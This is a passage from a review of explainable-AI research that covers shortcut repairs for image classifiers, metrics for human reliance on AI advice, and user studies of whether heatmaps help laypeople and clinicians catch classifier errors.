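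Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, use attributions more directly in the repair. Their method, DictXAI, rewrites each picture as a sum of dictionary elements, such as short pen strokes, and scores those elements instead of the pixels. They added a watermark to every handwritten 6 in a training set and trained a network on it. They then removed the elements whose attributions overlapped most with the watermark and trained a new network on the cleaned pictures.

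With the best amount of pixel removal, the new networks came within 0.7 percentage points of networks trained on clean data for all three watermarks the team tried. Removing pixels ranked by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation did worse and required removing more of the picture. Most other attribution methods failed to beat the unrepaired network on two of the three watermarks.

However, Schnake and colleagues used an exact mask of the watermark to decide which dictionary elements to remove. An engineer with such a mask could paint over the watermark directly. They also didn't test ranking the elements by overlap with the mask alone, without using the network. The advantage over pixels may therefore come mostly from the dictionary, which can separate a watermark from the digit beneath it.

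### Choosing a repair

The choice of repair depends more on what the engineer has available than on how the methods rank. With any repair, some of the first labeled examples should go to the validation set, because without enough examples from the minority groups the engineer can't tell a good repair from one that scored well by chance.

| What the engineer has | Repair to try first | What could go wrong |
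|---|---|---|
| Group labels and around 100 images in the smallest group | Deep Feature Reweighting, on images held back from the original training | The network may never have learned the valid feature |
| Group labels but only a few images in the smallest group | P-ClArC for speed, or RR-ClArC with enough validation data to tune it | The direction may overlap with valid features |
| Masks of the shortcut | Paint it out or spread it evenly over the classes, then try an attribution penalty | The network may turn to another shortcut |
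| One or a few faulty pictures with clean copies | Rank-one editing, starting with the last layer | The model may become consistent without becoming accurate |
| An expert's time but no idea what the shortcut is | CFKD | The generator may not suit the images, and the expert may face thousands of judgements |
| Only images and a suspicion | SpRAy to propose groups and an expert to correct them, then a repair that uses group labels | The clusters may follow some other feature |

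The tag on the hand X-rays fits several rows because anyone can paste it onto a picture in seconds, so the engineer can make as many clean pairs and minority examples as the repair needs. If retraining is practical, the simplest option is to paste the tag evenly across all the age groups. If it isn't, the engineer can use the same pictures to make the pairs for a rank-one edit or to find an accurate direction for P-ClArC.

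## Saying what user trust should achieve, and measuring it

Even a well-repaired classifier makes mistakes, so its users still have to decide which outputs to accept. A team might show them heatmaps to build trust, but a picture editor who trusts the doctor and nurse classifier more isn't necessarily better at spotting a wrong caption. Researchers have used "trust" to mean several different things.

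| What "trust" can mean | How to measure it | What a high value leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A good opinion of the system | Ratings on a questionnaire | Whether people act on that opinion |
| Accepting its outputs | Count how often the final answer matches the AI's | Whether the accepted outputs were right |
| Accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones | Count acceptances separately for right and wrong outputs | Why people accepted or rejected them |
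| Understanding the model | Ask people to predict its outputs | Whether they can tell when an output is wrong |

People can rely on a system without trusting it, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. For example, an editor with a deadline might accept a caption from a classifier known to be poor. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

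### More acceptance, same accuracy

Suppose users judge 100 cases with two possible answers, and the AI is right in 80 of them. The numbers below are invented.

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 70 | 76 |
| Right outputs rejected | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 10 | 4 |
| **Outputs accepted** | 80 | 92 |
| **Correct final answers** | 80 | 80 |
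| **Overreliance, as a share of wrong outputs** | 50% | 80% |
| **Underreliance, as a share of right outputs** | 12.5% | 5% |

With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong output always gives the right one. The number of correct final answers is therefore

right outputs accepted + wrong outputs rejected = 20 + right outputs accepted − wrong outputs accepted

The heatmaps led users to accept six more right outputs and six more wrong ones, so the accuracy of their decisions stayed at 80%. Measuring only acceptance would have shown an increase from 80 to 92 accepted outputs, which looks like a success. Ratings and understanding can improve decisions only by changing which outputs people accept.

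Accuracy can mislead as well. Users who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones get 40 + 10 = 50 answers right if they accept a random half of the outputs, and 72 + 2 = 74 right if they accept a random 90%. Their accuracy rises by 24 points although they are no better at judging the AI, and accepting every output would raise it further.

Reporting results separately for right and wrong outputs avoids both problems. For example, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations slightly improved people's overall reliance on AI advice. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so there was no sign that explanations helped them catch errors.

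### What the first answer adds

Some of the wrong outputs that users accept match what they already thought. In such cases, the AI hasn't talked anyone out of a right answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer before they see the AI's output and again afterwards. They use only the cases where the first answer and the AI's output differ, and they calculate two rates:

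relative AI reliance (RAIR) = (cases where the person switches to the AI's right answer) / (cases where the first answer is wrong and the AI is right)

relative self-reliance (RSR) = (cases where the person keeps a right answer) / (cases where the first answer is right and the AI is wrong)

The next table adds first answers to the 100 cases and assumes that nobody abandons an answer the AI agrees with.

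| First answer | AI's output | Cases | Correct in the end, without heatmaps | Correct in the end, with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | 100 | 80 | 80 |

RAIR rises from 50% to 80%, while RSR falls from 83% to 33%. Schemmer and colleagues also define overreliance more narrowly, as giving up a right answer for a wrong output, so it rises from two cases to eight rather than from 10 to 16. Comparing studies therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

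Reporting only one of the two rates can make a harmful explanation look helpful. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that scored features, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when people using the AI do better than either the people or the AI alone. In the example, the people alone would get 72 cases right and the AI alone would get 80. Without heatmaps, the users correct 10 of the AI's errors but reject 10 of its right answers. With heatmaps, they correct four errors and reject four right answers. They get 80 cases right either way, the same as the AI alone, so reliance isn't appropriate with or without heatmaps.

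*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow the AI from whether they follow it in the right cases. It defines the level of reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person sides with the AI, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the switch fraction. In the example, this share rises from 12 of 32 to 24 of 32, and the ideal is 20 of 32.

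An ideal user who sided with the AI in exactly those 20 cases would get 92 answers right. One who could side with it only 12 times would get at most 84, and one who had to do so 24 times would get at most 88. The actual users got 80 either way, so their losses divide up as follows:

| | Lost by following the AI too rarely or too often | Lost by following it in the wrong cases |
|---|---|---|
| Without heatmaps | 8 | 4 |
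| With heatmaps | 4 | 8 |

The heatmaps brought users closer to the right amount of reliance on the AI but made them worse at choosing when to rely on it. Telling people how accurate the AI is might correct how much they rely on it, but they need information about individual cases to choose better. It is generous to assume that the ideal user can always tell who is right. Guo and colleagues treat the result for this ideal user as an upper bound and also calculate a more cautious one.

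### Designing a fair test

A fair test of heatmaps has at least four groups:

- people working alone
- people who see the AI's prediction
- people who see the prediction and the model's confidence in it
- people who see the prediction and a heatmap

In the example, the prediction alone raises accuracy from 72% to 80%. Without the prediction-only group, that gain would seem to come from the heatmaps. The confidence group matters because a confidence figure takes less time to read than a heatmap and may give a better warning of errors.

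It is also useful to include a group that is shown random heatmaps. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. People who saw the AI's prediction with a random heatmap accepted more predictions, and were more accurate, than people who saw the prediction alone. The AI was much better at the task than they were, so anything that made them accept more of its predictions would have raised their accuracy. Real heatmaps helped more than random ones, and stating the AI's accuracy helped even more.

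The test also needs enough wrong outputs. If each person judges 20 cases with an AI that is right 80% of the time, they see only four wrong outputs and may have started with the right answer on only two or three of those. If the true rate of overreliance is 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 wrong outputs and about five with 400. The real margins are wider because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

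Schemmer and colleagues dealt with this by choosing 16 reviews per person so that the AI was wrong on half of them, although its usual accuracy was 86%. Researchers who do this can apply the measured rates to the real mix of right and wrong outputs. But people may accept fewer outputs from an AI that often fails, so the rates may be different when the AI performs at its usual accuracy.

Asking for a first answer also has a drawback, because people may stick to an answer they have already given. Schemmer and colleagues think this may explain the low RAIR in their own experiment. Schoeffer and colleagues add that in many real jobs the AI's output appears from the start. If the picture editor will see the caption along with the photograph, the main test should also show them together, and a separate group can work without the caption to show how well people do alone.

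A long series of tasks may also change how people behave. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, asked 47 people to work out the occupations of the people in 50 short biographies. They divided the tasks into ten blocks of five, with one wrong AI prediction in each block, so they could follow overreliance over time. In three of the four groups, their fitted trend showed overreliance rising by about 13 percentage points from the first block to the last. People also spent less time on each task, falling from about 24 seconds to about 10 among those who did all the tasks in one sitting.

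Giving people one block at a time, at least an hour apart, didn't clearly help, but the groups were small and participants found the repeated sessions annoying. People may have been getting tired or coming to trust the AI more with experience. A researcher can at least spread the wrong outputs evenly, randomize their order and report results by block.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured more than trust or simple acceptance. Twenty recorded participants' first answers, but only eight reported underreliance, while 13 reported overreliance. Twenty tested people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. Even careful measurements may therefore be weak evidence of how a radiologist would use a real system.

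### Studies that only ask for ratings

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, showed heatmaps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The heatmaps came from three versions of each image classifier. One was trained normally, one was trained on images altered to fool it (adversarial training), and one combined adversarial training with a step that smooths the network's internal feature maps. Students rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification."

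The students' average trust rating was 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing added. But the smoothed models, which they rated highest, made about twice as many mistakes on unaltered images as the ordinary models. On CIFAR-10, one of the two datasets in the student study, the ordinary model classified 90.9% of these images correctly and the smoothed one 80.8%. On the other dataset, the figures were 89.9% and 80.3%.

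The smoothed models' accuracy on CIFAR-10 images altered to fool them was 53.9% instead of 4.8%, so trusting them more could be reasonable for some uses. But the students never had to accept or reject a classification. The study shows that they preferred the smoother heatmaps, but not that the heatmaps would help anyone make better decisions.

Trust ratings can also fail to reflect changes in behavior. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, highlighting the important words raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, but average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without highlights and 4.40 with them. Participants who trusted the AI more had higher RAIR and lower RSR, so they tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong.

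### Testing understanding by forward simulation

In forward simulation, people predict a model's output from its explanation. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* to test whether more faithful heatmaps help people understand a model better. They recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree and gave them a task where prior knowledge wouldn't help.

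Each participant saw curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Every curve was a random line with a bump added for class A or a dip for class B, at a random position. The line had many other bumps and dips of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap to find the added one. The heatmap showed where to look but not which class the AI had chosen. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for another 20 without feedback.

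Each person was in one of four groups, whose heatmaps overlapped the relevant part of the curve by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Baer and colleagues made the less correct heatmaps by shifting the highlighted region while keeping the general appearance the same. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Heatmap correctness | People | Average forward simulation accuracy | People who could describe the AI's rule |
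|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% correctness than at 100%, but there was no further meaningful drop at 55%, and the data rule out a drop of 10 points or more between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Choosing a modestly more faithful attribution method may therefore make little difference to users, especially if its heatmaps are still poor.

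Of the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps, 23 correctly predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, while many others did little better than guessing, a split that the averages don't show. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. The other 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the AI, or found the pattern hard to put into words. When the heatmaps were only 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 75% of the answers correctly.

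Participants also rated the explanations, including how well they felt they understood the AI. With fully correct heatmaps, people who gave higher ratings tended to predict better, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.43 depending on the question. At lower levels of correctness, most correlations were close to zero. Even at 55% correctness, where the group predicted barely better than chance, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at 100%. A team with a real model rarely knows how correct its heatmaps are, so it can't tell from good ratings whether users understand the model.

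The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether poor heatmaps distracted people or merely failed to help them. Shifting one highlighted region is also a simpler error than the scattered ones that real attribution methods make. Forward simulation is a stand-in for real decisions, and Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn about this kind of test in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. An editor could learn to predict that the unrepaired classifier will label most women "nurse" and still not know whether the woman in a particular photograph is a nurse. The simulated AI was also always right, so the experiment can't show whether people who understood it would have caught its mistakes.

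## Whether heatmaps help people without special training

Real image classifiers are harder to predict than Baer and colleagues' simulated AI, which followed one simple rule. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background whether VGG-16, a network design from 2014, would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, everyone saw 12 similar training images with the network's answers. Half the participants also saw a Layer-wise Relevance Propagation heatmap for each training image. Nobody saw a heatmap of the photograph they had to judge.

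People with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them, a difference that only just reaches statistical significance. The published percentages imply this breakdown:

| What the network did | Photographs | Predicted correctly without heatmaps | Predicted correctly with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the animal | 6 | 79% | 80% |
| Reported an animal that wasn't there | 4 | 45% | 49% |
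| Missed the animal | 4 | 30% | 44% |

Most of the improvement came from photographs in which the network missed the animal. This is encouraging because people were worst at predicting those failures, but there were only four such photographs. Accuracy was also still low. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have got 71% right.

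The heatmaps had a larger effect on what people noticed. Among people who saw heatmaps, 84% of the features they thought the network was sensitive to were things a heatmap can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% among people who didn't. People with heatmaps paid less attention to the background, colours and picture quality, which can also affect the output.

Results vary with the model and the task. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested Grad-CAM on three classifiers and found that it helped people predict the outputs of only one (as reported by Kares, Speith and colleagues in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, 2025).

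Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, found that heatmaps did not help people predict the behavior of an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object it finds. They trained 68 people to predict how YOLOv5s, a 2020 detector, would perform on driving scenes. Everyone saw which vehicles it had found, missed or falsely reported, and one group also saw heatmaps. Both groups improved by similar amounts at predicting false alarms and judging whether covering part of a vehicle would change the output. Neither group got better at predicting which vehicles the detector would miss.

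Eye tracking showed that the areas people looked at were about as important to the detector as the areas the heatmaps highlighted, which may explain why the heatmaps added little.

### Adding up the bars

The strongest recent evidence that attributions improve understanding comes from tabular data. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 people recruited online to predict which of two labels a model would give to a wine, a patch of forest or a person's income. The models were small neural networks or collections of decision trees, and each table had only five columns. Some people saw only the values, while others also saw SHAP or LIME scores as bars, either with signs or with the negative scores removed.

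People who saw signed bars predicted the model's choices significantly better than people who saw only the values. But they could do this by adding up the bars, without learning much about the model. If two bars favour the first label by 3 and 1 and another favours the second by 2, the total favours the first label, and the model usually chooses that label too. Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted several reasoning strategies to people's answers, and adding up the bars was the only deliberate strategy that matched the sessions with signed bars.

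People who had practised with either kind of bar still did better after the researchers took the bars away, which is a better sign of learning. Without the bars, only 32% to 65% of the sessions after practice with signed bars still fitted the adding strategy, depending on the dataset. In the rest, people went back to watching a few columns.

Bars without plus or minus signs led to more varied reasoning and some mistakes. One student in an earlier interview study decided that a wine was the first type whenever "vinegar taint" had a higher score than alcohol, without checking how much of either the wine contained. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that image heatmaps that omit negative scores, such as Grad-CAM's, may also be harder to interpret. Their participants may have been better than average at reading such displays, because the team excluded 165 people who failed a comprehension check.

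### Accepting or rejecting a label

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen tested decisions like the picture editor's by asking 320 people whether labels were right. Each person judged 30 labels from ResNet-34, a 2016 network design. One experiment used everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and the other used 120 dog breeds.

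Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. One group saw nothing more, and each of the others also saw one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label
- a heatmap from a salient-object detector, a separate network that highlights the main object and knows nothing about the classifier
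- the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class

The team had also tried plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP in a pilot study, but dropped them because their heatmaps were too noisy to be useful.

The network labeled a third of the photographs correctly and another third incorrectly, and the researchers had altered the remaining third to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have been right about 67% of the time.

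| Shown in addition to the confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the similar photographs helped more than any heatmap, although their lead over Extremal Perturbation wasn't clearly significant. On dogs, nothing helped, and people who saw either Extremal Perturbation or the similar photographs did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence. With the altered dog pictures, people who saw a heatmap or similar photographs tended to accept more of the wrong labels.

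The results for heatmaps look better when Nguyen and colleagues leave out the altered pictures and weight the rest by how often each kind occurs. On ImageNet, an automatic rule that accepts labels with at least 55% confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people with heatmaps were right up to 88.8% of the time.

This advantage may not have come from information about the classifier, though. People who saw the salient-object heatmaps also beat the automatic rule by at least six points, even though those heatmaps don't depend on what the classifier has learned. These heatmaps may have helped people find the object, or just made them more suspicious, since this group rejected more labels than the others.

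For ordinary dog photographs, the automatic rule was right 81.1% of the time. People did worse than the rule both when they saw heatmaps and when they saw only the network's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues conclude from the heatmap result that heatmaps hurt, but part of the problem was asking people who don't know dog breeds to overrule the network. Showing people similar photographs raised their accuracy to 82.9%, slightly above the rule.

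Machine learning knowledge didn't obviously make heatmaps more useful. In a small follow-up on ImageNet, five researchers shown Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68.0%, and six shown similar photographs averaged 76.7%. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a study by Chu and colleagues in which Integrated Gradients heatmaps didn't significantly improve people's estimates of age from face photographs.

### Picking mushrooms

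The most favourable results on photographs come from a task with higher imagined stakes. In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues asked 410 people to imagine using an app to gather mushrooms for a stew. For each photograph, the app listed the most likely species, their probabilities and whether they were edible. The predictions came from ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-34. The team had trained ResNet-50 further on several thousand mushroom photographs, and made sure that some of the predictions were wrong.

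Some participants also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and, for each suggested species, the most similar training photograph. They made significantly more correct decisions than people without these explanations, and they trusted the AI more appropriately. A lesson on how the AI worked had no effect on decisions. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the team's own account, reports that they then repeated the experiment as a game at an art festival, collected usable data from 328 visitors, and again found better decisions with explanations.

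These experiments are good evidence that explanations can help ordinary people catch errors, but they don't show that heatmaps do. The app always showed heatmaps and similar photographs together, which the team later said "might not have been an ideal choice". A photograph of a poisonous lookalike lets a person compare caps and stems, whereas a heatmap shows only where to look. When the team later compared explanation methods in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, they said it was still unclear which ones work best.

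### Decisions from tables

In 2021, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues ran a similar comparison on tabular data in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* They recruited 300 people online and asked each to predict either whether a defendant would reoffend, using the COMPAS data from the US justice system, or whether a person in the US census had a high income. A third worked alone, a third saw an AI prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation. The models were a support vector machine for COMPAS and a small neural network for the census, both old and simple designs.

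On the census task, people did better with the AI than without it, but adding the explanation made no significant difference. On the COMPAS task, neither the prediction nor the explanation clearly helped. People followed right predictions somewhat more often than wrong ones, whether or not they saw an explanation. On the COMPAS task, ten of the 50 people who saw only predictions were more accurate than the AI, compared with three of the 50 who saw both predictions and explanations. Those numbers are too small to show that the explanations did harm.

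The explanations were anchors rather than attribution scores. An anchor is a short rule, such as a range of ages and a number of previous offences, that is enough to determine the model's prediction regardless of the values in other columns. The experiment therefore provides only indirect evidence about bar charts of SHAP scores. It could also easily have missed a small effect, though it was large enough to detect a medium-sized one.

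*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) may explain why some earlier experiments, such as the one with fake hotel reviews, found a benefit. The AI in those experiments was more accurate than both the people and the best human-AI team, so accepting more of its answers would help. Bansal and colleagues instead used an AI about as accurate as the participants, on three datasets. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations didn't increase that gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same tendency when they showed people Grad-CAM heatmaps, Extremal Perturbation heatmaps or similar photographs.

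### Why people miss the errors

A heatmap shows where the evidence for a label is in an image, but not what that evidence is. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, ResNet-34 labels a photograph of a bee-eater "lorikeet". Grad-CAM highlights the bird, as it probably would have if the label had been right. Photographs of real lorikeets show a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks, so a person who has never heard of either bird can see that something is wrong. For dogs, the heatmaps often covered much of the body without picking out any feature that distinguishes one breed from another.

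Similar photographs have the same weakness when the classes look nearly identical. A Gordon setter and a Bernese mountain dog look so alike to most people that pictures of one seem to confirm a wrong label on the other.

Alqaraawi and colleagues also noticed that when VGG-16 failed to recognize an animal, its heatmap usually highlighted very little. A person could see that the network had found no evidence of the animal, but not what evidence would have led it to recognize the animal.

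A heatmap is more likely to expose an error when it highlights something other than the object. In an example from Alqaraawi and colleagues, VGG-16 wrongly labelled a photograph "train", and the heatmap highlighted lines that looked like rails. An engineer could learn that the network uses rails to recognize trains. A user could already see that there was no train, so the heatmap explained the error but wasn't needed to find it.

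A heatmap can reveal an error that the user hasn't already noticed only if the user knows which features should matter. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied how people use that knowledge by asking 26 participants to think aloud. Half predicted whether a person in the 2018 US census earned more than $50,000, and half guessed people's professions from short biographies. Each participant first answered 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with the AI's prediction. Half of the cases also came with LIME scores, and the other half with two similar training examples, each shown with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

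The published counts for the income task show how people's answers changed:

| Explanation | AI's prediction | Right when working alone | Right with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME scores | Right | 48 of 65 | 56 of 65 |
| LIME scores | Wrong | 14 of 39 | 7 of 39 |
| Two similar cases | Right | 47 of 65 | 59 of 65 |
| Two similar cases | Wrong | 18 of 39 | 15 of 39 |

With LIME, people's gains when the AI was right and their losses when it was wrong almost cancelled out. With similar cases, they gained more and lost less, and their overall accuracy of 71% was higher than that of either people or the AI alone. The biography task gave a similar result.

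Chen and colleagues found three ways in which people came to override the AI:

- **A strong opinion about the answer.** One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can be well paid and ignored a prediction that contradicted this.
- **Disagreement with the explanation.** People rejected predictions when a feature seemed to have too much or too little weight.
- **A sign that the AI was unreliable.** The clearest was seeing that it had been wrong about both of the similar cases.

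LIME scores gave people little help with the third. Nearly balanced scores for and against a prediction could have warned participants, but few noticed the balance. The scores also seemed to weaken people's own opinions. In eight income cases, someone who had answered correctly on their own switched to the AI's wrong answer after seeing LIME scores. In five of these, the person admitted having no strong view and deferred to the AI. In the other three, the person agreed with some of the scores and accepted the prediction.

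The LIME scores did expose some wrong predictions. Across both tasks, people saw the scores in 47 cases where both the AI and their own first answer were wrong. In three of these, the person disagreed with the weight of a feature and changed to the right answer. When people saw similar cases instead of scores, they corrected themselves in 10 of 40.

This evidence is limited because the participants mostly worked in technology or research, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning, though not in judging incomes. Nobody saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so some of the switching to wrong answers may have come from the prediction itself. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which similar cases did worse than feature scores at encouraging appropriate reliance.

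### Ratings, performance and computed scores

A team could choose among heatmaps without such experiments by asking users which they prefer or by computing a faithfulness score. Kares and colleagues tested whether these methods would lead to the same choice. Their 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop or LIME that explained ResNet-50's classifications. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with heatmaps, estimated how often the network classified that class correctly, and predicted whether it would classify each of six more photographs correctly.

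| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backprop | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the classifier, from 1 to 5 | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about new photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Computed measures on which it was best, out of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 |

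Ratings didn't distinguish between the methods, but Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates of accuracy than the other two, and to fewer wrong predictions than LIME. Guided Backprop scored best on the computed measures, which included insertion, deletion and overlap with the object. The team had preregistered the prediction that it would also do best with people. Guided Backprop fails the weight-randomization test, so its success on the computed measures is a reason to be cautious about them.

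Grad-CAM's advantage was only two or three percentage points. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether any of the three was better than no heatmap. It also used a network design about nine years old, and none of the other image experiments described here used one newer than 2020.

Kares and colleagues also checked whether people made better estimates for classes whose heatmaps had better computed scores. They did for two methods each when the heatmaps were scored by deletion or by overlap with the object. With other measures, people made worse estimates for classes with better scores for at least one method. For example, people did better with Grad-CAM and LIME heatmaps that changed more when the image changed slightly, although researchers usually consider this a defect. Each of these results is based on only 12 classes, so a few unusual classes could have produced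 it.

Other studies also found that computed scores are a poor guide to usefulness. Nguyen and colleagues checked whether three common measures of whether a heatmap falls on the object correlated with the accuracy of people's decisions. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and close to zero for Extremal Perturbation and for dog images. Kares and colleagues report that *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* found no link between faithfulness scores and how well people could predict a classifier's output.

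### A meta-analysis of 27 articles

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. In comparisons covering 4,589 participants, people who had an AI with explanations did better on average than people working alone. In comparisons covering 7,706 participants, explanations added only a small benefit over the AI's predictions alone. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles reported a positive effect overall, so the case for explanations looks weaker with the larger collection.

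Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals. This is compatible with the advantage of similar photographs on ImageNet, because an average over many tasks can hide a difference that appears in only some of them. Still, a team shouldn't expect examples to beat heatmaps everywhere. Studies with a higher risk of bias also tended to report larger gains, so even the small average benefit may be an overestimate.

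## Whether heatmaps help doctors

Doctors are better placed than most people to spot an error from a heatmap, because they know which parts of an image should matter. A radiologist who suspects pneumonia expects to see signs of it in the lungs, so a heatmap that highlights a shoulder should look odd. Mistakes also do more harm in a hospital than at a picture desk. Many companies that sell software for reading chest X-rays already show users where the software found disease. For these reasons, medicine has become the most studied professional use of heatmaps.

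*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images, and 37 of them used feature attributions. About two-thirds of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and the review rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. The largest study, with 118 participants, was one of those eight, but it tested people who weren't medical experts.

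### How well heatmaps locate disease

Researchers can compare a heatmap with a radiologist's outline of the disease. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (2023) describes two such comparisons on chest X-rays. Arun and colleagues tested eight attribution methods and concluded that heatmaps need more scrutiny before doctors use them. Another team tested seven methods, and none matched radiologists overall.

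The comparison of seven methods used 668 X-rays and ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew their own to show how closely experts agree. The team turned each heatmap into an outline by keeping only the pixels above a threshold, then calculated the intersection over union:

IoU = area inside both outlines / area inside either outline

They also counted a hit whenever the heatmap's brightest pixel fell inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its IoU was on average 24% lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% lower. For lung lesions, the gaps were 76% and 66%. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

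Some of the shortfall comes from Grad-CAM's coarse grid. On an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell in a 14 by 14 grid is about 143 pixels across. If a lesion fills a quarter of one cell and the heatmap highlights the whole cell, the IoU is 0.25 even though the heatmap is in the right place. Overlap was worst for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

Poor overlap between a heatmap and the finding doesn't show whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. For pacemakers, tubes and other devices, the classifier's area under the ROC curve was 0.969, but Grad-CAM's brightest pixel fell on the device in only 36% of images. The classifier might have used something that tends to accompany devices, or Grad-CAM might have failed to highlight what the classifier used. Editing the devices out of some X-rays would help tell these explanations apart.

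Good overlap is also weak evidence. *Comparing Radiologists' Gaze and Saliency Maps Generated by Interpretability Methods* (Lanfredi, 2022) compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with the areas where five radiologists looked. On one measure, the heatmaps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did. This match makes the heatmaps plausible, but a network and a radiologist can use the same region for different reasons. The main results of the seven-method comparison also cover only X-rays that contained the finding, so they don't show what a heatmap highlights during a false alarm, when a doctor most needs a warning.

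### A biased model whose heatmaps revealed the bias

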